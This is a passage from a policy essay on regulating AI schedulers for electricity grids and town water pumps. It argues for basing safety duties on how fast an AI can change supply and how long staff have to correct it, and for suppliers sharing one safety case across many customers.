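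Delaying new tools can also make a grid less safe. In the MISO test described earlier, combining two suppliers' forecasts cut the average error by 600 MW. A rule that held back such a tool for a year would leave the operator with the larger average error for that year, to prevent a kind of attack that has never been documented. The European Union gave a related reason for its postponement, saying that missing standards and unprepared authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

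Company size is a crude basis for regulatory relief. Orrick notes that the EU's simplified documentation and lower penalty caps now extend to companies with fewer than 750 staff. If the aggregator developed its own scheduler and the high-risk duties applied, it would qualify for this relief even though it controls 350 MW.

It would make more sense to base duties on how much supply an AI allocator can change and how long staff have to correct it. An aggregator of chargers would then need a full safety case, because its chargers could act within seconds. A town with half a day of stored water might need only a sensor that the AI cannot override and a tested way to run the pumps by hand.

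Suppliers could also prepare much of the safety case once for all their customers. If 100 towns bought the same pump scheduler, sharing a safety case would cut each town's annual cost from $100,000 to $1,000. Each town would still have to check the assumptions that depend on its own network, such as how long its tank lasts on a hot day and whether anyone on duty can reach the pumps in time.
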